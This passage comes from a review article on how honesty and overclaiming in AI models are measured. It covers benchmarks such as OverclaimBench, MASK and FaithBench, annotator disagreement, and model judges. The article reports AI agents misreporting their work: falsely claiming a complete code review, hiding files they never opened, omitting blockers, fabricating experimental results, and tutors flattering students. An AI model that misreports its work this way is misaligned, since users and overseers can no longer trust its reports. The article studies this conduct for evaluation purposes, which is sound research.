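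Smyth and colleagues describe several recent tests that use different standards. Some compare an agent's report of success with the final state of its environment, and one compares an agent's stated plan with its actions. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks individual numbers in papers written by AI research agents. It cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, that found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected.

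Xiao and colleagues would judge agents by their beliefs instead. Under their definition, an agent has an "honesty bug" if it is supposed to report faithfully but makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its judgment at that moment. Suppose an agent runs a set of software tests, one fails, and the agent reports that all passed. If the agent noted the failure in its recorded reasoning, the report is dishonest. Without such evidence, the report is false but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive", because the agent may have misread the result. Under Smyth and colleagues' definition, the report is an overclaim in either case, provided the failed result was in the agent's context.

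The "inconclusive" verdict lets testers avoid forcing a label onto weak evidence, but it makes models harder to compare, because a model that reveals less of its reasoning gives testers fewer chances to catch a contradiction. Xiao and colleagues therefore want tests to report how many cases were inconclusive as well as how many were dishonest. Their article proposes a research programme and does not test any models.

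### When an omission is an overclaim

An agent can mislead its user without making a false statement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company's two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page titled "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company regards such omissions as misleading.

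Xiao and colleagues exclude omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence to keep the boundary of their definition clear. MASK treats omissions as evasion, which does not lower a model's honesty score. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that omissions still manipulate what users believe, and suggest measuring them in future work.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to read twelve studies of naps and report what they found, but two of the files won't open. The agent replies, "The studies suggest that naps improve memory." If the ten it read do suggest this, nothing in the sentence is false, but the researcher will assume that "the studies" means all twelve. If the researcher had only asked whether naps were worth trying, the same sentence would not imply that the agent had read all twelve.

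A sensible test is to count an omission as an overclaim if it would lead someone who knows the request to think the agent did something it did not do. Other omissions don't count, since a one-page summary has to leave things out. An annotator who sees only the final report cannot apply this test.

On this test, Smyth and colleagues have good reason to call omissions misleading. They prompted agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that hid a gap had given an incomplete answer to a direct question. But hiding a gap can be hard to distinguish from lying about it. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked" 240 proof files after opening 21. Both were labeled omissions, although some annotators would probably call the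 second an explicit false claim.

Omissions can also have practical consequences. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, compared with 42% for agents that left a gap undisclosed and 58% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

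An intervention's apparent effect can even depend on whether omissions count. In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate work to subagents or prohibited it. The table pools results from six models, and its last row is calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaims, as a share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
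| Explicit overclaims and omissions, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Explicit overclaims and omissions, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation seems to make agents more honest in the first row and less honest in the second. The last row improves because agents with subagents left far fewer reviews incomplete. A developer could cite any of these rows accurately, but a user who wants to know how often a report will mislead them needs the last row.

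### Rankings that flip

Changing the threshold for an overclaim can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that, in every 100 answers, model X makes 30 mild overclaims and 2 severe ones, while model Y makes 5 mild ones and 10 severe ones. Strict annotators, who mark both kinds, count 32 for X and 15 for Y, so they rank Y higher. Lenient annotators, who mark only the severe ones, count 2 for X and 10 for Y, so they rank X higher. This can happen even if the members of each group apply their rule perfectly and agree with one another on every answer.

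If a benchmark uses both strict and lenient annotators, whether X or Y wins depends on the share of strict annotators, *s*. On average, the annotators will mark 2 + 30*s* of X's answers and 10 + 5*s* of Y's as overclaims, so the two tie when *s* is 0.32. With 20% strict annotators, X wins with 8 marked answers to Y's 11, and with 50%, Y wins with 12.5 to X's 17.

How the labels are combined also matters. If 40% of the annotators are strict, averaging the labels favours Y (12 against 14), but a majority vote favours X (2 against 10) because the lenient majority outvotes the strict annotators on every mild overclaim.

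FaithBench has real examples of this effect. The table shows the percentage of each model's 75 summaries that contain hallucinations under three thresholds.

| Model | Unwanted only | Adding questionable | Adding benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |

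GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo when only unwanted hallucinations count, level with it when questionable ones also count, and behind it when benign ones count as well. These gaps are only three or four summaries, so they could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops further, from joint third of the ten models to seventh, because it often added benign information that was not in the passage. Whether someone prefers its summaries to Gemini's may depend on whether they want useful background or a strict record of the document. These models are old now, but newer ones can also differ in how many benign additions they make.

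OverclaimBench shows a larger reversal among models from 2026. Grok-4.6 explicitly and falsely claimed completeness in only 9.8% of the runs in which it left files untouched, the lowest rate of the twelve models, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok did not disclose the gap in another 65.9% of its incomplete runs, and Opus had no such omissions. When omissions count, Grok's rate rises to 75.6%, while Opus's stays at 59.0% and becomes the lowest.

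Some comparisons are unaffected because one model does better at every threshold. GPT-4o, for example, has fewer hallucinations than Mistral-7B in all three columns of FaithBench's results. FaithBench and OverclaimBench both publish separate counts for each kind of overclaim, which lets readers check whether a comparison holds at every threshold.

MASK tests whether a statement contradicts the model's belief, so it doesn't require judging degrees of exaggeration, but it still needs a rule for evasive answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, so its honesty score is 73.4%. Yet no model in Ren and colleagues' main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. The gap consists of evasive answers, refusals and cases with no consistent belief. A user who regards evasion as a failure of honesty would therefore give Claude a much lower score, and could rank the models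 differently.

Disagreement among annotators also doesn't affect calibration tests that use numerical confidence and a clear answer key, because no annotator has to decide how large an exaggeration must be to count as an overclaim.

### Changes that noise creates

Labelling mistakes can make a model appear to change when it has not. Suppose yes-or-no labels are right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent. If two people label the same answer, both will be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both will be wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Their labels match in those cases and differ in the other 32%.

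The same thing happens if the developer compares a new model with an old one. If the true label is the same for both models' answers on all 500 questions, the assigned labels will still differ on about 160. If the true label has changed on 10% of the questions, the assigned labels will differ on 35.6%, and only about a fifth of those differences will reflect real changes. Labels that are right 95% of the time would reduce the share of unchanged pairs whose labels differ from 32% to 9.5%.

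Contested labels distort overall scores less than comparisons of individual answers. If nothing has changed, about 80 of the 160 false changes will go in each direction and mostly cancel out, but the number of overclaims could still easily rise or fall by 25, or five percentage points, by chance. A three-point improvement on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a model has become more honest.

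Noise also makes real differences between models look smaller. With the same labels, a model that never overclaims will appear to do so 20% of the time. A model with a true rate of 10% will score 26%, and one with a true rate of 30% will score 38%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent. If the same annotator labels both answers and misreads "linked to" the same way each time, the mistakes will not create a false change, but they may make the labels look more reliable than they are.

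FaithBench scores are vulnerable to noise because its annotators often disagreed at first and it has only 75 summaries per model, so changing one label moves a model's score by 1.3 points. MASK is larger, but its automated verdicts also contain errors. If those verdicts were 86.4% accurate and their errors were independent, two verdicts would differ about 23.5% of the time even when the correct verdict was the same. The real rate may well be lower, since a model judge that applies the same rules is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

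Sampling adds to the uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of lying on MASK was 1.4 points lower than that of Llama 3.1 405B, the next-best model in the main table, or about 21 of 1,500 examples. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 points, so even perfect labels would not reliably show which model lies less. Scale Labs, which publishes a MASK leaderboard, groups models by statistical significance instead of ranking them by raw score. This prevents readers from overinterpreting small gaps, but it cannot correct for a rule that favours evasive models.

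OverclaimBench partly avoids the problem of contested labels because a program determines which files an agent touched. When Smyth and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the judge's eight verdicts for each incomplete run, the main rates changed by less than one percentage point on average. This rules out much random variation in the judge's answers, but people might consistently label the same reports differently.

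Calibration tests that use numerical confidence are free of this kind of noise only if their answer keys are right. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that is always correct and always 100% confident will look overconfident by five percentage points.

### Calibration errors that change sign

Different readings of a probability word can also reverse the sign of a calibration error. If 70% of the statements a model calls "likely" turn out to be true, a tester who reads "likely" as 60% will find that the model underclaims by 10 points, while one who reads it as 85% will find that it overclaims by 15 points.

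The expected calibration error hides this reversal because it ignores the sign of the gap. The first tester would want the model to sound more certain and the second would want it to sound less certain, but they would report errors of 10 and 15 points and might think they had found the same problem.

The choice of number can also change which model looks better calibrated. Suppose a second model uses "likely" for statements that are true 80% of the time.

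| Meaning given to "likely" | First model, right 70% of the time | Second model, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Underclaims by 10 points | Underclaims by 20 points |
| 85% | Overclaims by 15 points | Overclaims by 5 points |

The first model scores better if "likely" means 60%, and the second scores better if it means 85%. Averaging the two interpretations does not solve this. If half of the users read "likely" as 60% and half as 85%, the average is 72.5%, so the first model looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it misleads both groups.

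Tests of numerical confidence avoid this effect, but they may miss overclaims in the prose users read. A model could report 70% confidence when asked for a number and still write "naps almost certainly improve memory" in its answer.

MASK, FaithBench and OverclaimBench do not score a model by comparing its degree of confidence with its accuracy, so they cannot report a calibration error with the wrong sign. This also means they cannot show whether a model writes "certainly" when it should write "probably".

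### High scores on poor labels

A high score can be misleading if the labels are poor. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared experts' ratings of classroom teaching quality with those of GPT models and of encoders, a type of language model often used to classify text. Even the experts' ratings had very low reliability. On standard measures, the encoders achieved record results that looked "super-human" on every task.

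Methods that accounted for the unreliable labels showed that some of the models' apparent skill came from spurious correlations, and that both models and people had non-random racial biases. Hardy also estimated that adding ratings from GPT models to a process that included people would make the final ratings worse.

Labeling errors can make a less accurate model look better on an overclaim benchmark. Suppose annotators label 100 headlines and get 20 wrong because they treat every use of "linked to" as an overclaim. A model that judges every headline correctly will match only 80 of the labels, while a model that has learned the annotators' mistake can match all 100.

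Models can still be useful where experts disagree. On some of the teaching tasks, Hardy found that encoders could cut the cost of human rating by 80% while reducing bias. But the standard scores did not distinguish those tasks from the ones where the models had serious flaws.

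## Whether model judges inherit, hide or settle the disagreement

Language models increasingly label text in place of people. A model judge can grade ten thousand claims quickly, and it usually gives each one a single answer, even when people would disagree.

Suppose annotators disagree about whether the headline "Afternoon naps linked to better memory" overclaims, and a model judge passes it. The judge may have inherited a human bias, such as trusting confident prose. It may have hidden the disagreement by giving the same answer every time to a question people disagree on. Or it may have settled the matter, if the annotators who flagged the headline would admit on a second look that they had misread it.

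A model judge could inherit annotators' bias, hide their disagreement and settle it, all on different items. Each possibility needs different evidence. To show that a judge has inherited a bias, researchers need a more reliable standard than the annotators, and they must find that the annotators and the judge depart from it in the same direction. To show that a judge hides disagreement, they need several people's labels for each item and the judge's repeated labels for the same items. To show that it settles disagreement, they need people to recheck the items without seeing the judge's answers, including items on which the judge and the original label agreed, because both may be wrong.

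### The majority-label trap

Most studies report only how often a judge agrees with people, which can be misleading. Suppose many annotators label a set of headlines and split 60/40 on some of them. On those headlines, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a judge that always gives the majority label will match a random annotator 60% of the time.

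| Expected matches | 60 unanimous headlines | 40 split headlines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 60 | 20.8 | 80.8 |
| An annotator and a judge that always gives the majority label | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| An annotator and the same judge after three mistakes on unanimous headlines | 57 | 24 | 81 |

The judge scores higher than human agreement, but this doesn't show that it has better judgment. Its advantage comes entirely from never matching the minority label on a split headline. If the minority is right about half of those headlines, the judge gets 20 of them wrong and still scores 84%. It could also mislabel three headlines that every annotator got right and still score slightly above human agreement.

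Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found this problem in real data. One of their datasets was MNLI, which contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, each labeled by five people. They had Claude 3 Sonnet label each pair 20 times and compared its most common answer with the human majority. They then sorted the pairs by how many of the five people had agreed.

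| People who chose the majority label | Share of pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between human and model majorities | Alpha among the model's repeated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Over all pairs, the model seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. But when all five people chose the same label, the model chose a different one 11% of the time, and 20% of the time on SNLI, a similar dataset. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the pairs by agreement, which makes the alphas between people extreme in the lower rows. The model's results on the unanimous pairs are therefore more informative than the gap between the columns.

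Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that labelled at random. It compared well with the simulated people when they often disagreed, and its weakness became obvious only as they agreed more. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer will match one of them.

Annotators can all be wrong, just as 97 of 100 people probably were about the added words "said the report", so the model may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with them. The models are also from 2024, and the researchers did not tune the prompts. The 11% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current judge errs, but sorting items by human agreement is still a good way to test one.

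*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a similar check in a study of how AI models respond when users dispute the models' claims. Two experts independently labelled 100 responses. Where they agreed, the model judge matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most questions, but only 44.9% of the time on a four-way label for what happened to the disputed claim. Agreement on that label rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four options to keeping or dropping the claim, so most of the judge's mismatches were over finer distinctions that both experts had drawn the same way.

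How well judges agree with people also depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, which gave eleven models the annotation tasks from 20 datasets, with the original human instructions where possible. On a dataset about whether summaries are consistent with their sources, GPT-4o's kappa with the combined human label was 0.72, close to the 0.74 that individual annotators reached. On one set of categorical judgments about conversations, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for individual annotators. On a set about the safety of conversations, its kappa was negative.

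The result on summaries is encouraging because that task is closest to checking claims against a source. But on graded tasks, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. The expert and non-expert labels came from different datasets, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. If the speculation is right, a model judging overclaims will be more like a reader who reacts to the wording than one who checks the method.

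### Eight models and two human raters

James and colleagues relied on model judges at almost every step of RIGOURATE, a project that scored claims in machine-learning papers. They took the papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two conferences that make their peer reviews public. To limit the effect of reviewers' subjectivity, they kept only papers that all the reviewers had given the same overall score. After they excluded unreadable files, 872 papers remained.

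Eight models then decided by majority vote which sentences in each abstract and introduction were the writers' own claims, and found 10,641. They also picked out the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim, and each model scored every claim for overstatement from 0 to 1. James and colleagues kept all the scores for training because they accept that people can legitimately disagree about overstatement, but used the average for testing.

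This preserves disagreement among models but reveals little about disagreement among people. Choosing papers with identical review scores probably removed many of the claims that experts would dispute. Experts may still disagree about the remaining claims, since two reviewers can give a paper the same score and object to different sentences.

The alpha of 0.62 between human ratings and the models' scores comes from a small check in which two evaluators with PhD-level expertise each rated 30 claims. If alpha behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.33 to 0.80 for 30 claims, or about 0.43 to 0.76 if the two evaluators rated different claims, making 60 in all. James and colleagues also drew the claims from the full range of scores, which makes agreement easier.

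A check this small can show that the models' scores are related to human judgment and can roughly separate extreme cases, but not whether the models are right about borderline claims or how they perform in a particular subfield. James and colleagues also do not report how closely the two evaluators agreed with each other. If two experts would typically agree at 0.6, the models' 0.62 is about as good as one could expect, but if they would agree at 0.9, the models do much worse than an expert would.

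The project's other checks don't fill this gap. James and colleagues removed one model at a time and compared the remaining seven models' majority with the majority of all eight. For identifying claims, alpha was at least 0.98 whichever model they removed. But the two panels share seven members, so they can differ only when a vote is close. The high alpha shows that no single model controls the result, but it doesn't show that the models agree with each other.

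The effect of the reviewers' comments is also hard to interpret. When the models were given a comment, 73% of the lowest scores rose and 79% of the highest fell. James and colleagues suggest that the comments calibrated the scores. Random variation would produce the same pattern, because a score that is unusually low by chance will tend to be higher the next time. Scoring each claim twice without a comment would show how much of the change is random.

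James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores. In one demonstration, they kept a paper's evidence fixed and changed the claim. The best model gave 0.85 to a version that began "We formally prove" and 0.1 to one that began "Our observations suggest". The evidence contained experiments but no proof, so most people would probably accept that ordering. On the test claims, the model's agreement with the panel's average was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. That figure measures how well the model reproduces the panel's scores, including any mistakes the panel's eight models share.

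### Confident and hedged wording

Human labels can be least reliable when a text sounds most certain. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some responses authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

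The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed, but this doesn't show whether confidence raised the ratings or better responses sounded more confident.

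This bias is especially harmful when labelling overclaims, because excessive certainty can make an error harder to notice. If developers train a judge to match labels with this bias, or choose the judge that matches them best, they may reward it for trusting confident text. Hosking and colleagues did not test model judges, so their study does not show that judges have inherited the bias.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how judges treat hedges. Five models checked answers to factual questions against reference answers. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some answers and "I am confident that" to others, without changing whether the answers were correct. The table shows results for answers written by GPT-4.

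| Judge and answers | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers accepted | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong answers rejected | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct answers accepted | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong answers rejected | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

The smaller judge seemed much better at catching wrong answers when they were hedged, but only because it rejected hedged answers far more often, whether they were right or wrong. Confident phrases also made it reject more answers, so it was not simply rewarding confidence. The larger judge was much less affected. All five models are old, and newer judges may be even less sensitive.

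Human judges did not show this bias against hedging, which counts against the simplest version of inheritance. The models may have absorbed the bias from human preferences during training, but the experiment did not trace its source. A judge with this bias would penalize a model for admitting doubt. In comparisons of two answers, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the model judges' preferences to the weaker model's.

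The evidence on medical spin fits inheritance better. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) tested 22 models on the cancer abstracts from the 2014 trial in which spin raised clinicians' ratings of treatments. The models were more susceptible to spin than the human experts. People and models erred in the same direction on the same abstracts, but this doesn't prove that the models learned the error from people.

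Yun also found that models could generally recognize spin, and that suitable prompts reduced its effect on them. So a model may identify an abstract as misleading when asked about spin, but still overrate the treatment when asked only how well it works. The models also carried spin into their plain-language summaries. A judge that compares such a summary only with the abstract could rate it as faithful.

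### Agreement between models

A model can be very consistent on items that divide people. In the MNLI data, human agreement was barely above chance, but alpha among Claude's repeated labels was 0.93. Rerunning the same judge would therefore give almost no sign that people disagree. If a dataset keeps only the judge's answer, its users will see one clear label instead of a divided distribution.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each mislabel 10% of headlines. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of headlines and both be wrong on 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will both be wrong on 10% but agree on every headline, which makes them look more reliable than the independent judges.

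*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports how often two model judges were both wrong about the same case when checking whether AI tutors were sycophantic, meaning that they told students what the students wanted to hear. The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed and found sycophancy in 10 that both had passed. With a sample this small, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

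The researchers also reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic, so the judge that flagged the reply was nearly always right by the researchers' standard. Both kinds of case suggest that the judges erred mainly by passing sycophantic replies. The difficult replies often mixed reassurance, hedging, partial concession and correction, much as a press release may overstate a finding in one sentence and qualify it in the next.

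Models can also agree with each other much more than they agree with people. In *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants notice time-sensitive safety problems, two automated judges had a kappa of 0.93. When a single person audited the recorded labels, kappa was 0.71 on one part of the data and 0.53 on another. Part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.71 arises because the judges made a yes-or-no decision, while the person had the harder task of choosing among four labels.

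*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns of the same problem when a model checks other models. A model that rates judges may fail in the same ways they do, so even its agreement with a person is not evidence that it is independent of those judges.

Disagreement between models is more visible when they can choose middle categories. In May 2026, a fact-checking company had five leading models label 1,000 claims from its users as true, mostly true, misleading or false. All five gave the same label to 328 claims. They labelled 204 of these "true", 120 "false", four "misleading" and none "mostly true". For 211 claims, one model answered "true" and another "false".

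Much of this pattern follows from how often each model used the middle labels. Gemini 3 Pro chose "mostly true" for about 3% of the claims and "misleading" for another 3%, so the models could rarely have agreed unanimously on a middle verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 chose one of these two labels for 45%. Overclaims often belong in the middle because they exaggerate something that is partly supported. How often a developer sees a middle verdict would depend greatly on which of these models they used.

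The company's comparison had no human labels, so it cannot show which model was right or whether people would have split on the same claims. Two of the models could search the web, which matters for recent events. Still, using only one model would have hidden the disagreement.

Two models with identical instructions can also apply different thresholds. In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 800 claims made by peer reviewers. On claims checked against the authors' replies, Claude was stricter, giving "partially supported" or "not supported" to many claims that GPT labeled "supported". When the models disagreed, a person saw both labels without knowing which model had given which, and could choose either or assign a new one. This procedure deals with differences in threshold between the models, but the person never sees a claim if both models give it the same overly lenient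 label.

A different threshold doesn't always change a study's conclusions. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person relabelled 521 pieces of citation data that a model had judged. The person chose the middle label, for partial matches, 312 times and the model 265 times, partly because the model treated the preprint and published versions of a paper as a worse mismatch than the person did. Their kappa was 0.67, but replacing the model's labels with the person's changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

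A judge can also hide a disagreement about which standard to apply. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines automatic labels that were supposed to identify factual errors but in practice penalized answers for including details that weren't in a reference text. In one test, the labels wrongly flagged 52.9% of factually correct answers. The rate fell to 23.2% after the researchers removed the extra details.

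Faithfulness and factual accuracy can both be legitimate standards, but if a judge of one and a judge of the other use the same label, "hallucination", a user cannot tell that they measured different things.

### Using judges to find labelling errors

Models are more useful for settling disagreements caused by human mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used four models with four different prompts to relabel 640 items from datasets on factual consistency. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers labelled the item again without seeing either one, then discussed any disagreements.

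| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Some of the errors were obvious. One source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. In the dataset, the claim "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with this text, and the experts reversed the label. An annotator who had overlooked the relevant words would probably accept the correction, so the models helped to settle the disagreement in this case.

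But the models were often wrong too. The percentages imply that they disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels, and that the experts agreed with them on about 84 of those, or 46%. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would therefore have introduced more errors than it removed. The models did better when they were more confident, and more than two-thirds of the labels they disputed with over 95% confidence were wrong.

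Nahum and colleagues did not recheck items on which the models matched the original label, so any error the models shared with the first annotators stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer. The true rates of labelling error in the samples are therefore probably higher than the reported 6% to 21%, and the models' corrected accuracy may be too high.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to the models. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. At least one model disagreed with the dataset's label on 41 items in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time in QAGS-C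 and 87% in SummEval.

This is weaker evidence that models settle disagreements than the percentages suggest, because the reviewers saw the original label, the models' explanations and the exact words to which the models objected. The published figures imply that reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models had flagged a statement labelled acceptable in the dataset, but in only 27 of the 40 where both had passed a summary labelled as containing an error. The models may have been better at finding errors than at clearing summaries, but highlighting a phrase and giving a reason can also persuade a reviewer to mark a small discrepancy they would otherwise have let pass. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can influence reviewers.

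The rule for breaking ties also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority of five votes: the original label, the two models' labels and the two reviewers' labels. When both models opposed the original label, the reviewers' votes cancelled out and the models' label won by three votes to two. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

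The reviewers also applied their own definitions of hallucination, and may have used a lower threshold than the original annotators. The review raised the share of summaries labelled as containing hallucinations from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C, and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% in SummEval. Some of the new labels may correct oversights, while others may reflect a stricter standard. Part of Gemini's accuracy gain of 8.5 percentage points on QAGS-C could therefore come from moving the standard closer to its own.

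Other researchers use models to find possible errors but let people decide. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, a model judge and human annotators flag passages that may be wrong. Medical experts then assess some of these using their own training, and fact-checkers compare passages with authoritative publications. Both groups read a passage for errors before they see the flagger's comments, which should make them less likely to adopt someone else's objection.

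*JEV-as-a-Judge* goes further in checking for shared errors. The researchers compared their own judge, JEV, with GPT-6 and had a person relabel items on which one or both judges disagreed with the benchmark, along with a set of control items. They treat accuracy on the corrected labels as a sensitivity test, not as the judges' true accuracy.

### Judging research proposals

Models may do worse when experts have to weigh evidence that is hard for anyone to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Assessing the promise of future research is different from deciding whether a statement overclaims, but both require expert judgment about how much an argument establishes.

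Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement with other researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for revised judgments held with strong confidence. Some differences were real disagreements about which methods would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these was 77%.

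The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues had removed most of the contested pairs, so a model could gain little by siding with a narrow majority. As with the unanimous sentence pairs in MNLI, people agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

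The comparison is imprecise because each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the human figure combines scores from different researchers, who had not always read both proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Both people and models might reach different verdicts with more effort and access to the background literature. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 had reasoned only briefly and had no web search.

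## Ways to build labels when annotators disagree

Developers need human labels to check a model judge's answers, so they still have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. They can try to prevent disagreements, settle them afterwards or publish them. The best method depends on why the annotators disagreed. Rechecking a label can correct a mistake, but it will not make a strict annotator and a lenient one agree unless someone decides how strict to be.

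### Training and adjudication

Kraus and Kroll recommend training annotators with practice rounds and running a small pilot study before the real labelling starts, then keeping work sessions short because tired people make more mistakes. They suggest using the pilot to find out whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements or whether the task depends on personal judgment.

Training mainly reduces slips and disagreements caused by unclear instructions. It takes time (Pei and Jurgens used four rounds of practice), and the resulting agreement may not hold for people who missed the discussions. Researchers can check this by giving the guidelines to new annotators and measuring agreement again.

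Correcting slips by adjudication takes little extra work, because the adjudicator looks only at disputed items. It misses any mistake that all the annotators made. If the annotators had different thresholds for calling something an overclaim, the final label reflects the adjudicator's threshold. Counting the adjudicator's ratings can also inflate agreement figures, as in Haber and colleagues' study.

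### Merging categories

Annotators often disagree most about the middle categories, so researchers sometimes merge them. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, studied false or misleading health claims that cite a real scientific publication as proof. They had annotators read fact-checkers' articles about such claims and give each link in an article one of four labels:

- **Misrepresented:** the claim relied on this publication and distorted it.
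- **Misrepresentable:** nobody had distorted the publication, but a similar claim could.
- **Maybe misrepresentable:** the annotator was unsure.
- **Not applicable:** none of the above.

Alpha for the four labels was 0.36 on 221 links. Most disagreements involved the two middle labels. When Glockner and colleagues merged these with "not applicable", alpha rose to 0.75 for the same annotations and was 0.73 on another 706 links.

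The researchers had stopped counting disagreements about whether someone could misuse a publication, which they did not need to know, and no annotator had changed their mind. Merging is riskier when the middle category matters. Merging "slight overclaim" with "no overclaim" sets a high threshold for calling something an overclaim, and merging it with "serious overclaim" sets a low one. Glockner and colleagues also published the four original labels, so other researchers can group them differently.

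They also specified that a claim misrepresented a publication if it was not fully accurate and did not follow from that publication. A claim did not count if it followed from a publication that was itself wrong, or if refuting it required outside evidence.

Even with two categories and a clear rule, the annotators missed many cases. A single annotator found 78.3% of the links that at least one of two annotators had labelled "misrepresented". If that is an average for the two, both flagged only about 57% of those links. Glockner and colleagues accepted this loss and used one annotator for the remaining links, because they wanted good examples and could remove mistakes later. A study of how often overclaims occur would undercount them if it used only one annotator.

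### Splitting the question

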